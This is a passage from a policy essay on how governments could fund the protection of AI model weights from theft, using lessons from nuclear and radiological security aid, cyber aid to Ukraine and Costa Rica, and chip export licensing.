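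All these sites held licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state agency and were already subject to security rules, but the rules were broad and did not require any particular measure, such as cameras or alarms. Among the 26 sites that GAO visited, one kept an irradiator on a wheeled pallet down the hall from a loading dock. Another had a lock's combination written on the door frame. At a third, an official estimated that at least 500 people could reach the radioactive sources without an escort.

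NNSA did not show its assessments of hospitals' weaknesses to the inspectors who enforced the rules, because it thought hospitals would otherwise be less frank about their faults.

### Why some sites refused

Of the 14 sites that refused upgrades, nine had managers who would not accept any help from NNSA, three did not want the full set of upgrades, and the other two either faced bankruptcy or planned to have their sources removed. Four of the 14 were in large urban areas that NNSA considered high risk. Of the sites that had received or refused an upgrade by 2012, only about 4 percent had refused. Most of the 1,503 sites had done neither, so the final share could have been higher.

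One was a big-city hospital that the police also considered high risk. Its managers worried about the cost of upkeep after the warranty, and its radiation safety officer thought the existing security was adequate and said budget pressure made it hard to justify spending more. If its costs were typical, the hospital gave up about $318,000 of equipment to avoid paying $10,000 a year. That choice makes sense for an owner that counts only its own losses. A blood bank put off its upgrade because it planned to move within three years. After GAO raised the case with NNSA, the blood bank volunteered for the upgrade, and officials drew up a plan to secure the irradiator by October 2012.

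The statement that hospitals signed was not legally binding, so NNSA could not make them keep the equipment running. Nine hospital and police officials told GAO that this limited the programme's impact. In a GAO recording, GAO official Gene Aloise said that many hospitals would probably never secure their sources unless the programme became mandatory.

AI developers would have a much stronger reason to refuse. A hospital's yearly upkeep was about 3 percent of the cost of its equipment. In the previous section's budget for a small developer, yearly running costs are more than 60 percent of the equipment cost, because most of the money pays for staff.

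### From alarms to removal

By May 2014 the programme had upgraded more than 650 American buildings of all kinds, according to GTRI, the NNSA initiative that then ran it. NNSA has since focused more on removing the radioactive sources. In a law for fiscal year 2019, Congress set the goal of eliminating every caesium blood irradiator in the country by the end of 2027, with the owners' consent. According to *Office of Radiological Security* (Hirsch, 2025), NNSA removes the device for free for owners who agree, a service it values at $500,000, and refunds half the price of a replacement X-ray machine once it is working.

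Removal therefore costs NNSA roughly as much as an upgrade with five years of support, plus half the price of the X-ray machine, and leaves nothing to guard. By the end of 2025 NNSA had eliminated 389 of 436 blood irradiators, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) reports that 94 percent were gone or under contract for removal. Hirsch says the scheme inspired similar work in Britain and Switzerland.

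The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) states that the programme would generally stop paying for protective equipment and pass maintenance and warranty costs to the sites. The department asked for about $186 million for its radiological security work, and Congress provided $258 million. The department says the extra money is for projects such as removals, replacement technology, and cyber and transport security. For 2027 it has asked for $193.1 million and plans to offer advice and training to sites whose radioactive sources cannot be eliminated. A hospital that accepted alarms a few years ago on the promise of several years' support could therefore have to pay for upkeep sooner than it expected.

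Participation was still voluntary in 2024, and the NRC had not yet carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012.

When a donor pays to replace a caesium irradiator with an X-ray machine, officials can watch the caesium leave. AI weights have no obvious equivalent of this swap. A donor could pay a laboratory to delete a dangerous model and use a safer one, but officials could not be sure that the laboratory had deleted its last copy.

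### Six ways to pay

Suppose a security project costs a developer $8 million and is worth $6 million to it because it protects the company's commercial lead. The project is worth much more than $8 million to everyone else, but the company won't buy it unless someone covers the $2 million gap. The table compares six ways to cover it.

| Instrument | What goes in | What the public gets | How it fails |
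|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Cash, before or after the work | The work named in the contract | The company exaggerates how much it needs |
| Tax credit | Part of the company's spending, taken off its tax bill | More spending on security, of the company's choosing | It is worth nothing to a company that owes no tax |
| Equipment in kind | Machines and their installation | Known equipment in a known place | The company lets it decay |
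| Shared security service | Salaries of testers and monitoring staff | Skills that a small company can't hire | One break-in at the service exposes every client |
| Loan | Money that the company repays | Security, with most of the money returned | The company goes bankrupt |
| Purchase contract that requires security | Payment for a service the government wants anyway | Security for the model it buys | The company protects only the copy the government uses |

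A **grant** of $2 million would be enough, but only the company knows that the gap is $2 million, and it has a reason to claim it is $8 million. A donor can discourage inflated claims by paying a fixed share of the cost, such as half, after the work is finished, as NNSA does with X-ray machines. A company that has to pay the rest itself is less likely to ask for things it does not need.

With a **tax credit** of 25 percent, the company would also receive $2 million, and officials wouldn't have to judge each project. But a young AI company often makes no profit and owes no tax, so the credit would have to be payable in cash to help it. Tax inspectors would also struggle to tell a security server from an ordinary one. A foreign donor can't offer a tax credit, because only the company's own government collects its taxes.

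The hospitals received **equipment in kind**. A donor can see what it has bought and choose equipment that works at many sites. But it pays the full $8 million in this example, four times what the company needed. A developer may also not want the equipment, since it could suspect that a foreign government had put a backdoor into a machine that handles its weights.

A **shared service** saves money when several companies each need the same specialists for only part of the year. If ten developers would each spend $1 million on their own testers, and one team could serve them all for $4 million, the service saves $6 million. Nevo's proposal for an American programme, published by the think tank IFP, includes several shared services, such as intelligence on threats to AI companies and quarterly mock attacks. Companies would have to quickly fix any serious faults the attacks revealed. According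 to Hirsch, NNSA worked with industries that use mobile radioactive sources to develop a shared system for tracking them, and wants private firms to produce and sell it so that it doesn't depend on public money.

A **loan** needs a low interest rate to change the company's decision. If the company would otherwise borrow at 8 percent and the government lends it $8 million for five years at 2 percent, the company saves $480,000 a year. The five years of savings are worth about $1.9 million today, which almost closes the gap. A government that itself borrows at 4 percent loses $160,000 a year, or $800,000 over the five years. If one borrower in ten fails without repaying, the government loses another $800,000 on the average loan. The government could also cancel part of the debt each year that the company passes a security test, which would give the company a reason to keep the equipment working.

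A **purchase contract** for $20 million of services gives the company $2 million if a tenth of the price is profit. The security condition ends with the contract, so protection may lapse when the government stops buying. Officials would have to write the condition to cover every copy of the weights. Otherwise the company could guard the government's copy and leave the same file on a badly protected research machine. Purchase contracts suit a company such as Cohere, which already sells to governments, better than a university laboratory that sells nothing.

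### What governments already pay for

It is unclear how much public money had gone to protecting developers' weights by late 2026. Better documented funding is for related purposes. Canada's promise of up to C$240 million to Cohere was for computing capacity. The US Department of Energy is asking for money to keep nuclear experts who can test leading AI models for information about nuclear and radiological weapons. These tests help show how dangerous a stolen model would be, but they do not make models harder to steal.

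Some public research may also help developers indirectly. IFP's proposal would build on an existing programme for rewriting insecure software at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The mock attacks, pilot data centres and vetting of AI staff in the same proposal were only recommendations.

Nuclear companies already receive money for a comparable purpose. The Department of Energy gives American reactor designers technical help and direct funding to help their designs meet international nuclear inspectors' requirements. By the time it wrote its 2027 budget request, the department had trained 27 designers and was working directly with eight developers.

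### Would the companies have paid anyway?

Suppose a donor gives ten developers $8 million each and four of them would have bought the same security without help. The donor has then spent about $13.3 million for each of the six companies that gained new security.

Hospitals had been free to install better locks and alarms for years before the hospital programme, which suggests that owners do not buy much security on their own. But the comparison makes the case for paying AI developers look stronger than it is, because a hospital loses little commercially if someone steals its caesium, whereas a developer's weights may be its most valuable property. The developer already has a good reason to stop ordinary hackers, so a donor would probably waste most of what it spent on basic protection. The case is better for defences against states, because the developer's own losses would justify only part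 of the cost.

A government could instead require companies by law to pay for their own security. This costs taxpayers little, and companies can't refuse. But the hospitals show that a vague rule achieves little, and a donor can't make rules for a company in another country. The company's own government could set a firm minimum for all companies, with foreign money paying only for measures above it. Otherwise the government would have a reason to keep the minimum low so that donors covered more of the cost.

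### Competition and trade rules

A subsidy distorts competition to the extent that it pays for things the developer would have bought anyway. If a developer would have spent $3 million of its own on security, an $8 million grant frees that $3 million for hiring researchers or cutting prices. The other $5 million buys security the developer would not have paid for, so it gives less of an advantage, although customers may prefer a supplier with better security.

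Helping only one company can still do harm. A company that spends more on security than its competitors is at a disadvantage. Supporting all of them on the same terms would remove that disadvantage, while supporting only one would shift it to the rest. Competitors also have reason to doubt that donors are neutral. The US Department of Energy says that its help with nuclear inspection requirements makes American reactor designs easier to sell.

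The European Union bans its members from giving companies aid that distorts competition, unless the aid qualifies for an exemption or the European Commission approves it. Aid of up to €300,000 over three years is allowed, but a security project for one developer would cost many times that. France could seek approval to help Mistral, but this would take time. The ban doesn't apply to American or Canadian donors, although since 2023 the Commission has been able to investigate foreign subsidies to companies operating in the EU. The World Trade Organization's main subsidy agreement covers goods, and AI developers mostly sell services, so a WTO complaint would be harder to bring.

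Support is possible under all of these rules, but they favour instruments that require the company to pay part of the cost, and open schemes with published criteria over a private deal with one company.

### Inspectors and trade secrets

Donors have to check that the security they pay for works, but an inspector testing a developer's network might see its training code, its customer list or the research methods that make its models better. A competitor or the inspector's own government might pay well for any of these.

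IFP's proposal would have the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA lead the mock attacks. An American company might accept that, particularly if it already works with those agencies. A company in Seoul or Abu Dhabi would be letting a foreign government's intelligence and military agencies practise breaking into its systems. A private testing firm chosen jointly by the donor and the company would be easier to accept. The company would keep the detailed findings, and the donor would receive only the results.

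Testers can also avoid the real weights by putting a worthless file of the same size on the company's servers and trying to get it out. The donor would learn whether the defences held. Testers who got in would still know how they did it, and that knowledge is dangerous until the company fixes the fault. A donor that sees only a pass or a fail must also trust the testing firm, which has a reason to keep its client happy.

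### The hold a donor gains

A developer that relies on a government for a third of its security budget will find it hard to refuse that government's other requests. Officials could ask for early access to a new model or ask the company to turn away a foreign customer. The risk is greatest with a shared service, since the company may have dismissed its own security staff and could not replace them quickly. Vetting also gives a government leverage, because officials who can withdraw a clearance can decide who works on the company's most sensitive projects.

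A contract can limit the donor's influence over the company by listing the only reasons for which the donor may stop paying, such as a failed test or a refusal to let testers in. It can also require notice, so that the company has time to hire replacements. If several donors shared the cost, each would have less influence, but they would need to agree before acting on a real breach.

If the donor could not suspend payments at all, it would have little more than an unenforceable promise like the one hospitals gave NNSA. The Pentagon's halt to construction at Shchuch'ye is a better model, since that dispute was about the plant itself. A similar clause for an AI developer would let the donor suspend payments over the security of the weights, but not over the company's customers, prices or products.

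## Designing a fund for AI weight security

Governments already pay for computer security in other countries, most of all in Ukraine, and a fund for model weights could copy much of their approach. It would take other parts, such as the legal agreements and the lessons about upkeep, from the nuclear programmes. But some of the nuclear tools worked because nobody can copy uranium and because the donors had plenty of their own, and neither is true of model weights.

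### Cyber aid to Ukraine

Since December 2023 Western governments have coordinated their civilian cyber aid to Ukraine through the Tallinn Mechanism, which Estonia's foreign ministry proposed. As in the Global Partnership, each member decides which projects to pay for, and there is no common account.

EU Cyber Direct's *From National Initiatives to Regional Impact* describes the steps. A Ukrainian ministry, or an operator such as the Chornobyl nuclear power plant, submits a request to an online catalogue. One group of officials checks whether the project is technically sound, and another judges whether it is important enough. Donors then choose from the approved list. Their own development agencies and contractors buy the equipment and run the project, so Ukraine does not receive the money.

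By early 2025 many projects had approval and willing donors but were moving slowly because nobody coordinated the donors, agencies and Ukrainian recipients. Ukraine's digital ministry got a project office started that May, and Estonia's development agency paid for it until Britain and Italy took over in 2026, according to ESTDEV's *Two years of the Tallinn Mechanism*. In its first year the office helped complete seven projects worth nearly €6 million, and about 70 more were waiting for donors to decide. By November 2026 members had completed more than ten projects and were working on about 30, according to Ukrinform's *На кіберстійкість України міжнародні партнери виділили цьогоріч понад €32 мільйони*.

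The total committed through the Tallinn Mechanism is uncertain. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting* (2026) gives €302.6 million as of March 2026. The previous autumn, the Government of Sweden's *Tallinn Mechanism Partners Commit Over 241.7 million euros* (2025) gave a total of €241.7 million, including €60.9 million newly announced for 2025. Adding the €60.9 million again gives exactly €302.6 million, so the later figure may include the 2025 money twice. New funding has also slowed. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Україна запропонувала новий механізм оперативної кібердопомоги на зустрічі Талліннського механізму в Римі* puts the allocations for 2026 at €32.4 million by early November, about half the 2025 sum.

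President Trump's freeze on American foreign aid in January 2025 did more damage than any of the delays. The Mechanism lost roughly half its funding, according to the Estonian diplomat Tanel Sepp in The Record's *Europe urged to seize ‘opportunity’ by replacing US funding* (2025). The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* reports that the State Department kept one programme for Ukraine's government and critical infrastructure but cut the civilian support it had shared with its allies. Much of the money had paid for licences from large American software companies, which could improve their products by studying Russian attacks. Sepp wanted European firms to take over some of this business but admitted that few could compete.

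Ukraine's cyber defence agency recorded 4,315 incidents against civilian bodies in 2024, 70 percent more than in 2023, but serious incidents fell by 70 percent to 58, reducing their share of the total from about 7.6 percent to 1.3 percent. Western aid probably helped. An Aspen Institute report, summarised in The Record's *Western cyber aid to Ukraine faces strain as Russia's war drags on*, credits the aid with securing cloud systems and removing Russian intruders from Ukrainian networks. But Ukraine was also improving its own defences, and the Russians may have changed their targets. Columbia SIPA (2024) noted that, after years of such aid, it was still unclear how to assess its effect, and proposed a framework for measuring it.

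Much of this aid also works by limiting damage and restoring service. In June 2026, Ukraine joined the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which sends specialists to deal with large attacks (Poireault, *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, 2026). A developer can't undo a leak of its weights the way a power company can restore its systems after an attack, so a weight fund would have to spend far more of its money on prevention.

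### Costa Rica after the 2022 attacks

In spring 2022 two ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock files and demand payment, disrupted the Costa Rican government so badly that the president declared a state of emergency. A year later the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023) announced $25 million in aid. The State Department ran the programme, which covered training, software, hardware and a permanent centre to monitor government networks (Defense One, 2023). The US military added $9.8 million over three years for a second centre in the security ministry (SOUTHCOM's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security*, 2023). The two grants total $34.8 million, slightly more than the five-year budget for one small AI developer, which reached $33 million.

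The clearest change is in staffing. Before the attacks, three people looked after the state's cyber security from eight to four on weekdays, which is 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Pacheco (2026), in *Micitt*, reports that 21 specialists now work in shifts around the clock. Keeping one post filled at all hours takes about five people, so 21 can fill four posts. Gezer Molina, who heads the team at the science and technology ministry (MICITT), said incidents always come at night, at weekends or on holidays.

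Delivery took years. MICITT's *Memoria 2025-2026* says the American project supplied security tools and technical support to ministries and essential services, but officials were still reviewing how much of the money remained to be paid out. Other donors had joined by then. South Korea trained about 25 officials in digital forensics, and the European Union delivered equipment for two laboratories in March 2026, according to FIAP's *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026).

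The attacks have continued, with the ministry handling 15 incidents in 2025 and 35 by late November 2026. Molina said none of the 2026 incidents had paralysed an institution. After the American aid began, ransomware hit the state oil company RECOPE, and American experts came to help restore its systems (Diálogo Américas' *Costa Rica-US Cybersecurity Collaboration Uncovers Chinese Espionage*). Microsoft ranked the country ninth in the world for the impact of ransomware (Murillo 2026, *Costa Rica entre los 10 primeros en el mundo en recibir ataques*). A rising count may reflect more attacks or better detection, the same difficulty auditors had with nuclear thefts.

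The ministry has given security tools to many of the country's 84 municipalities, but very few of them are connected to its monitoring centre. Molina compared the team to firefighters in a connected institution, where an alert lets them contain an attack, and to forensic police in an unconnected one, where they can only collect evidence afterwards. Collecting evidence after an attack would be almost useless for protecting model weights.

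### What would carry over

The table goes through the six mechanisms. Training would transfer with the fewest changes and removal with the most.

| Mechanism | What carries over | What breaks | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Terms on tax, liability and inspection | An inspector could copy what he or she inspects | Testers from several countries, who never touch the real weights |
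| Shared pledge | A public target that brings in small donors | Donors can count ordinary computer spending | Count only payments for agreed tests and services |
| Pooled fund | Confidential requests to a neutral office | No agreed standard or inspector exists | The fund writes its own short list of tests |
| Installed protection and upkeep | Survey, quick fixes, handover | Software ages in months | Buy a service and set the money aside in advance |
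| Removal | Very little | Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone | Make fewer copies, or train a less dangerous model |
| Training | Nearly all of it | Graduates leave for better pay | Pay for posts as well as courses |

### Copying leaves no gap to find

An inventory can reveal a uranium theft afterwards, even if every alarm failed, but an inventory of weights can only list the copies the developer made on purpose and the people who opened them. The developer therefore has to detect a theft of weights while the file is leaving. Molina said that a well-prepared attacker can get into a system and take information out within minutes, though a tight limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of a very large file.

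The doubt also builds up. Suppose thieves would succeed in one year out of ten, and monitoring catches four thefts in five. After a quiet year, the chance that somebody has a copy is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent.

After five years with no detected theft, the probability that the weights have been stolen is about 10 percent. Without monitoring, it would be 41 percent. A plant manager this unsure about plutonium could settle the matter by ordering a new count, but counting can't show whether weights have been stolen, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

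A developer could alter each authorised copy of the weights slightly, so that investigators could trace a stolen copy to the machine it came from. This would help only if the stolen copy turned up, as it might if a criminal published it. An intelligence service would keep it secret.

Removal fails for the same reason, since an employee may have another copy on a disk at home. Paying for deletion makes sense only as a way to close a badly guarded storage site before anyone steals the weights, so the donor would have to act while it still had good reason to think that no copy had leaked.

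The conversion of research reactors, which let owners do the same research with fuel that is useless for a bomb, is a better precedent than the airlifts. A fund could pay a laboratory to leave the most dangerous data out of training, if the laboratory could do most of its work with the weaker model. It could also pay for access to a better-guarded model on someone else's machines, so that the laboratory never held the weights. Either swap would need to leave the laboratory at least as well off, as Kyoto University was with its new reactor fuel. A laboratory that studies pathogens might reasonably refuse, because it works on the dangerous data.

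### When the donor might be the thief

Russian officials suspected American inspectors of spying but did not have to fear that they would steal plutonium, which the inspectors had no use for and could not have carried out. A foreign engineer who installs security software on a developer's servers, however, might be able to steal the model weights, and the developer might never find out.

The governments best able to help protect model weights are also among those best able to steal them, because the people who best understand state hacking work for the states that do it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which gives the Tallinn Mechanism technical advice, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Ukraine accepts this because Russian attacks are a much greater danger to it than British spying. A company in Seoul or Abu Dhabi may not see an obvious enemy that it shares with the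 donor, and it would have to wonder about the donor's motives.

Even an honest donor would have a conflict of interest. If its security agency discovered an unknown flaw in a widely used program while helping a developer, reporting the flaw would protect the developer, but keeping it secret would let the agency use it against other targets. The developer couldn't tell which the agency had chosen. The donor could promise never to exploit what its staff learn, but nobody could verify that it kept the promise.

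Splitting the work between donors would protect a developer better than a donor's promise not to hide a way into the equipment. A fund could buy each of the independent layers of defence that RAND recommends from a different country. If each supplier has a 10 percent chance of having hidden a way in, and a thief must get through two layers, the chance that both are compromised is 1 percent, provided the suppliers don't cooperate and neither machine handles the readable weights alone. Close allies who share intelligence would not count as independent. The developer should also choose the equipment from an approved list, since it would have good reason to distrust equipment chosen for it.

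Commercial rivalry could also make a fund harder to accept. In 1996 opponents in Congress asked why Americans should pay to house Russian officers, and their successors could ask why taxpayers should pay to protect a competitor of OpenAI. Strong security slows research, so a developer might suspect that a rival's government was offering it to hold the company back. A fund would look more neutral if part of the money came from governments without leading AI companies, and if it made the same published offer to every developer that qualified. Its grants would still raise the competition law questions that come with any payment to firms.

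Developers would still depend on donors even if every donor were honest. After Russian forces destroyed or seized data centres, Ukraine quickly moved government data to cloud platforms. NATO CCDCOE's *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026) raises the question of what follows when a state relies so deeply on foreign technology companies for its functions. A developer should therefore hold its own encryption keys and be able to change suppliers, although this costs more than taking what one donor offers.

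### Pledges without a standard

The G8's 20 billion dollar pledge left much room for dispute over which spending was new. A pledge for weight security would leave more, because a better firewall protects a company's payroll data as well as its weights, and there is no agreed standard for how much of its cost should count toward the pledge. The nuclear donors at least had the IAEA's guidance, the convention on physical protection, and visiting experts who compared sites with both. Weight security has only RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard, and nobody is responsible for inspections.

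A fund could get around this by making part of each payment depend on testers failing to get a decoy file off the developer's servers. A few attempts would prove little. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success, the developer would still pass three attempts about 34 percent of the time, but would pass ten only about 3 percent of the time. Ten serious attempts a year would be expensive, since testers able to imitate a state are scarce, and the results apply only until someone changes the system. I would still prefer test results to a certificate that lists the equipment in the building.

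The pledge should also cap each donor's share of the fund. If a donor that pays half of the total leaves, the others have to double their payments to fill the gap, as the Tallinn members found in 2025. With a cap of a quarter, they would have to raise their payments by at most a third. But the cap might leave the fund smaller at the start, when the largest donor is keenest to contribute.

One advantage of a pooled fund over separate national programmes is that a developer could describe its weaknesses to one office instead of 15 governments. But that office would then hold information on how to break into every developer it funds, which would make it a major target for state hackers. Each developer should therefore keep its own detailed findings, and the fund should keep only scores and payment records. This would make it somewhat harder for the fund to spot problems that developers share.

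Some of the money should come without conditions so that the fund can act fast. At the Tallinn Mechanism's meeting in Rome in November 2026, Serhii Prokopenko, of Ukraine's security council staff, proposed a rapid-response fund, and the partners reacted well. Three years of choosing projects one by one had evidently left a gap for urgent needs. A catalogue with two rounds of review could not help a developer fix a serious flaw within a few days.

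### Protection that ages in months

Unpatched software loses its protective value much faster than a fence does, so the handover used in Russia would suit AI weights badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a fence loses 5 percent of its value each year and a security program without updates loses 5 percent each month. After two years the fence keeps 90 percent of its value and the program 29 percent. In Russia, the US Energy Department could install a system, support it for three years and hope that the site would manage afterwards. A developer whose support ended on the same schedule might be badly exposed within months.

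So a donor should buy protection as a service, including updates and the people to act on them. It should also show that the money will be there, which it could do by paying in advance into an account that a later government can't easily empty. Covering one small developer's running cost of $5 million a year for five years would take a deposit of about $22.9 million at 3 percent interest. Legislatures dislike tying up money like this, and the donor would lose some of its influence over the recipient unless the account paid out only after each year's tests. Ukraine's experience still supports paying in advance, because a frozen budget can end a software licence at once.

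The nuclear programmes generally refused to pay guards' salaries. A weight fund with the same rule would leave out the $3.1 million of that $5 million that goes to staff. It would have to pay salaries, or recipients would end up like the Russian sites that had good cameras but nobody to monitor them.

Training also fits in here. Courses on handling insiders, testing defences and responding to alarms would work much as the IAEA's do, and donors can run them without seeing anyone's weights. They would need rewriting more often, and screening students would matter more because someone who learns how to stop an intruder also learns how intruders work. The larger weakness is that graduates leave. Costa Rica's experience suggests funding permanent posts and a centre where graduates can work, and sharing what they learn. Molina said that warnings from Costa Rica had let the Dominican Republic block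 attacks minutes before they arrived. A network of developers could share warnings similarly, though rivals would probably share less than friendly governments do.

### Existing proposals

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a Nunn–Lugar programme for AI. The proposals that come closest would pay for other things.

The UN's proposed global fund for AI capacity would help countries that lack the means to build and use AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes similar help for developing countries, including training and infrastructure, and takes the World Health Organization's assistance programmes as one model. It also calls for controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms and data across borders. Spreading AI more widely is a fair aim, but it would create more places to guard, so a successful capacity fund would leave more countries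 needing help from a security fund. The two funds could share a budget, with a fixed part of each grant going to protection.

Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The prime minister's office said in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The list does not include payments for security abroad, but the independent checks could still help a fund, which needs inspectors that several governments trust.

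*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty against building AI far more capable than people. Its main measures would limit the computing power used for training, track AI chips and restrict some research. If states adopted it, developers would train fewer models worth stealing, and the chip records would help a fund find the ones that existed. According to the draft, the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

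*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is the closest proposal to a weight security programme. Member states would build a computing cluster together, secure enough to resist state spies, and train a model on it. They could then use the model remotely, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. Security would be one of the benefits of joining, so no member would be treated as an aid recipient. But sending out the weights would undo much of that security. If each site had a 2 percent chance of a theft in a year, keeping copies in ten countries as well as at the cluster would raise the chance of at least one theft to about 20 percent. Remote access would be much safer, though members would have to trust whoever ran the cluster not to cut them off.

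### Making chip exports depend on security

A government that controls exports of AI chips could require security instead of paying for it. Developers need advanced chips, and the government could license sales only to buyers that protect their model weights. Even the threat of export controls can persuade companies to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the American government's risk review of new models is voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse risk export controls or some other intervention.

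A security condition on a chip license works only if the chips are worth enough to the buyer. Suppose security for one developer costs $33 million over five years, and the company would recover $9 million of that in protected business. The company's gain from the licensed chips would then have to exceed its gain from the next best choice by more than the remaining $24 million.

| Policy (invented figures, in millions of dollars) | Gain from the licensed chips | Net cost of security | Grant needed |
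|---|---|---|---|
| Grant with no licence condition | – | 24 | 24 |
| Condition, with no good alternative to the chips | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Condition, with a rival supplier | 14 | 24 | 10 |

In the second case, the condition is enough by itself and the donor pays nothing. In the third, the company buys from the rival supplier unless a donor adds $10 million, so a condition without a grant would lose both the sale and the security. Combining the condition with a grant costs the donor less than half as much as a grant alone.

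Export licence conditions also reach companies that would refuse a gift. But they don't provide skilled staff, and a company that can't hire security engineers won't find them just because a licence requires it. Conditions also depend on the same missing standard and inspectors, and mistrust is a worse problem because the exporting government decides who passes and its chipmakers want the sale. They have the most force before the chips are delivered. After that, the exporter can only threaten to withhold the next order, spare parts or support, though the weights still need guarding every day.

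For the richer developers, I think it is better to start by making security a condition of chip licences, and to use grants for what the condition can't provide, such as shared testers. The condition would miss the laboratory for which aid made the most sense, the one that adapts a published model to its own unpublished pathogen data, because it could do the work on a few rented machines and never apply for a licence.
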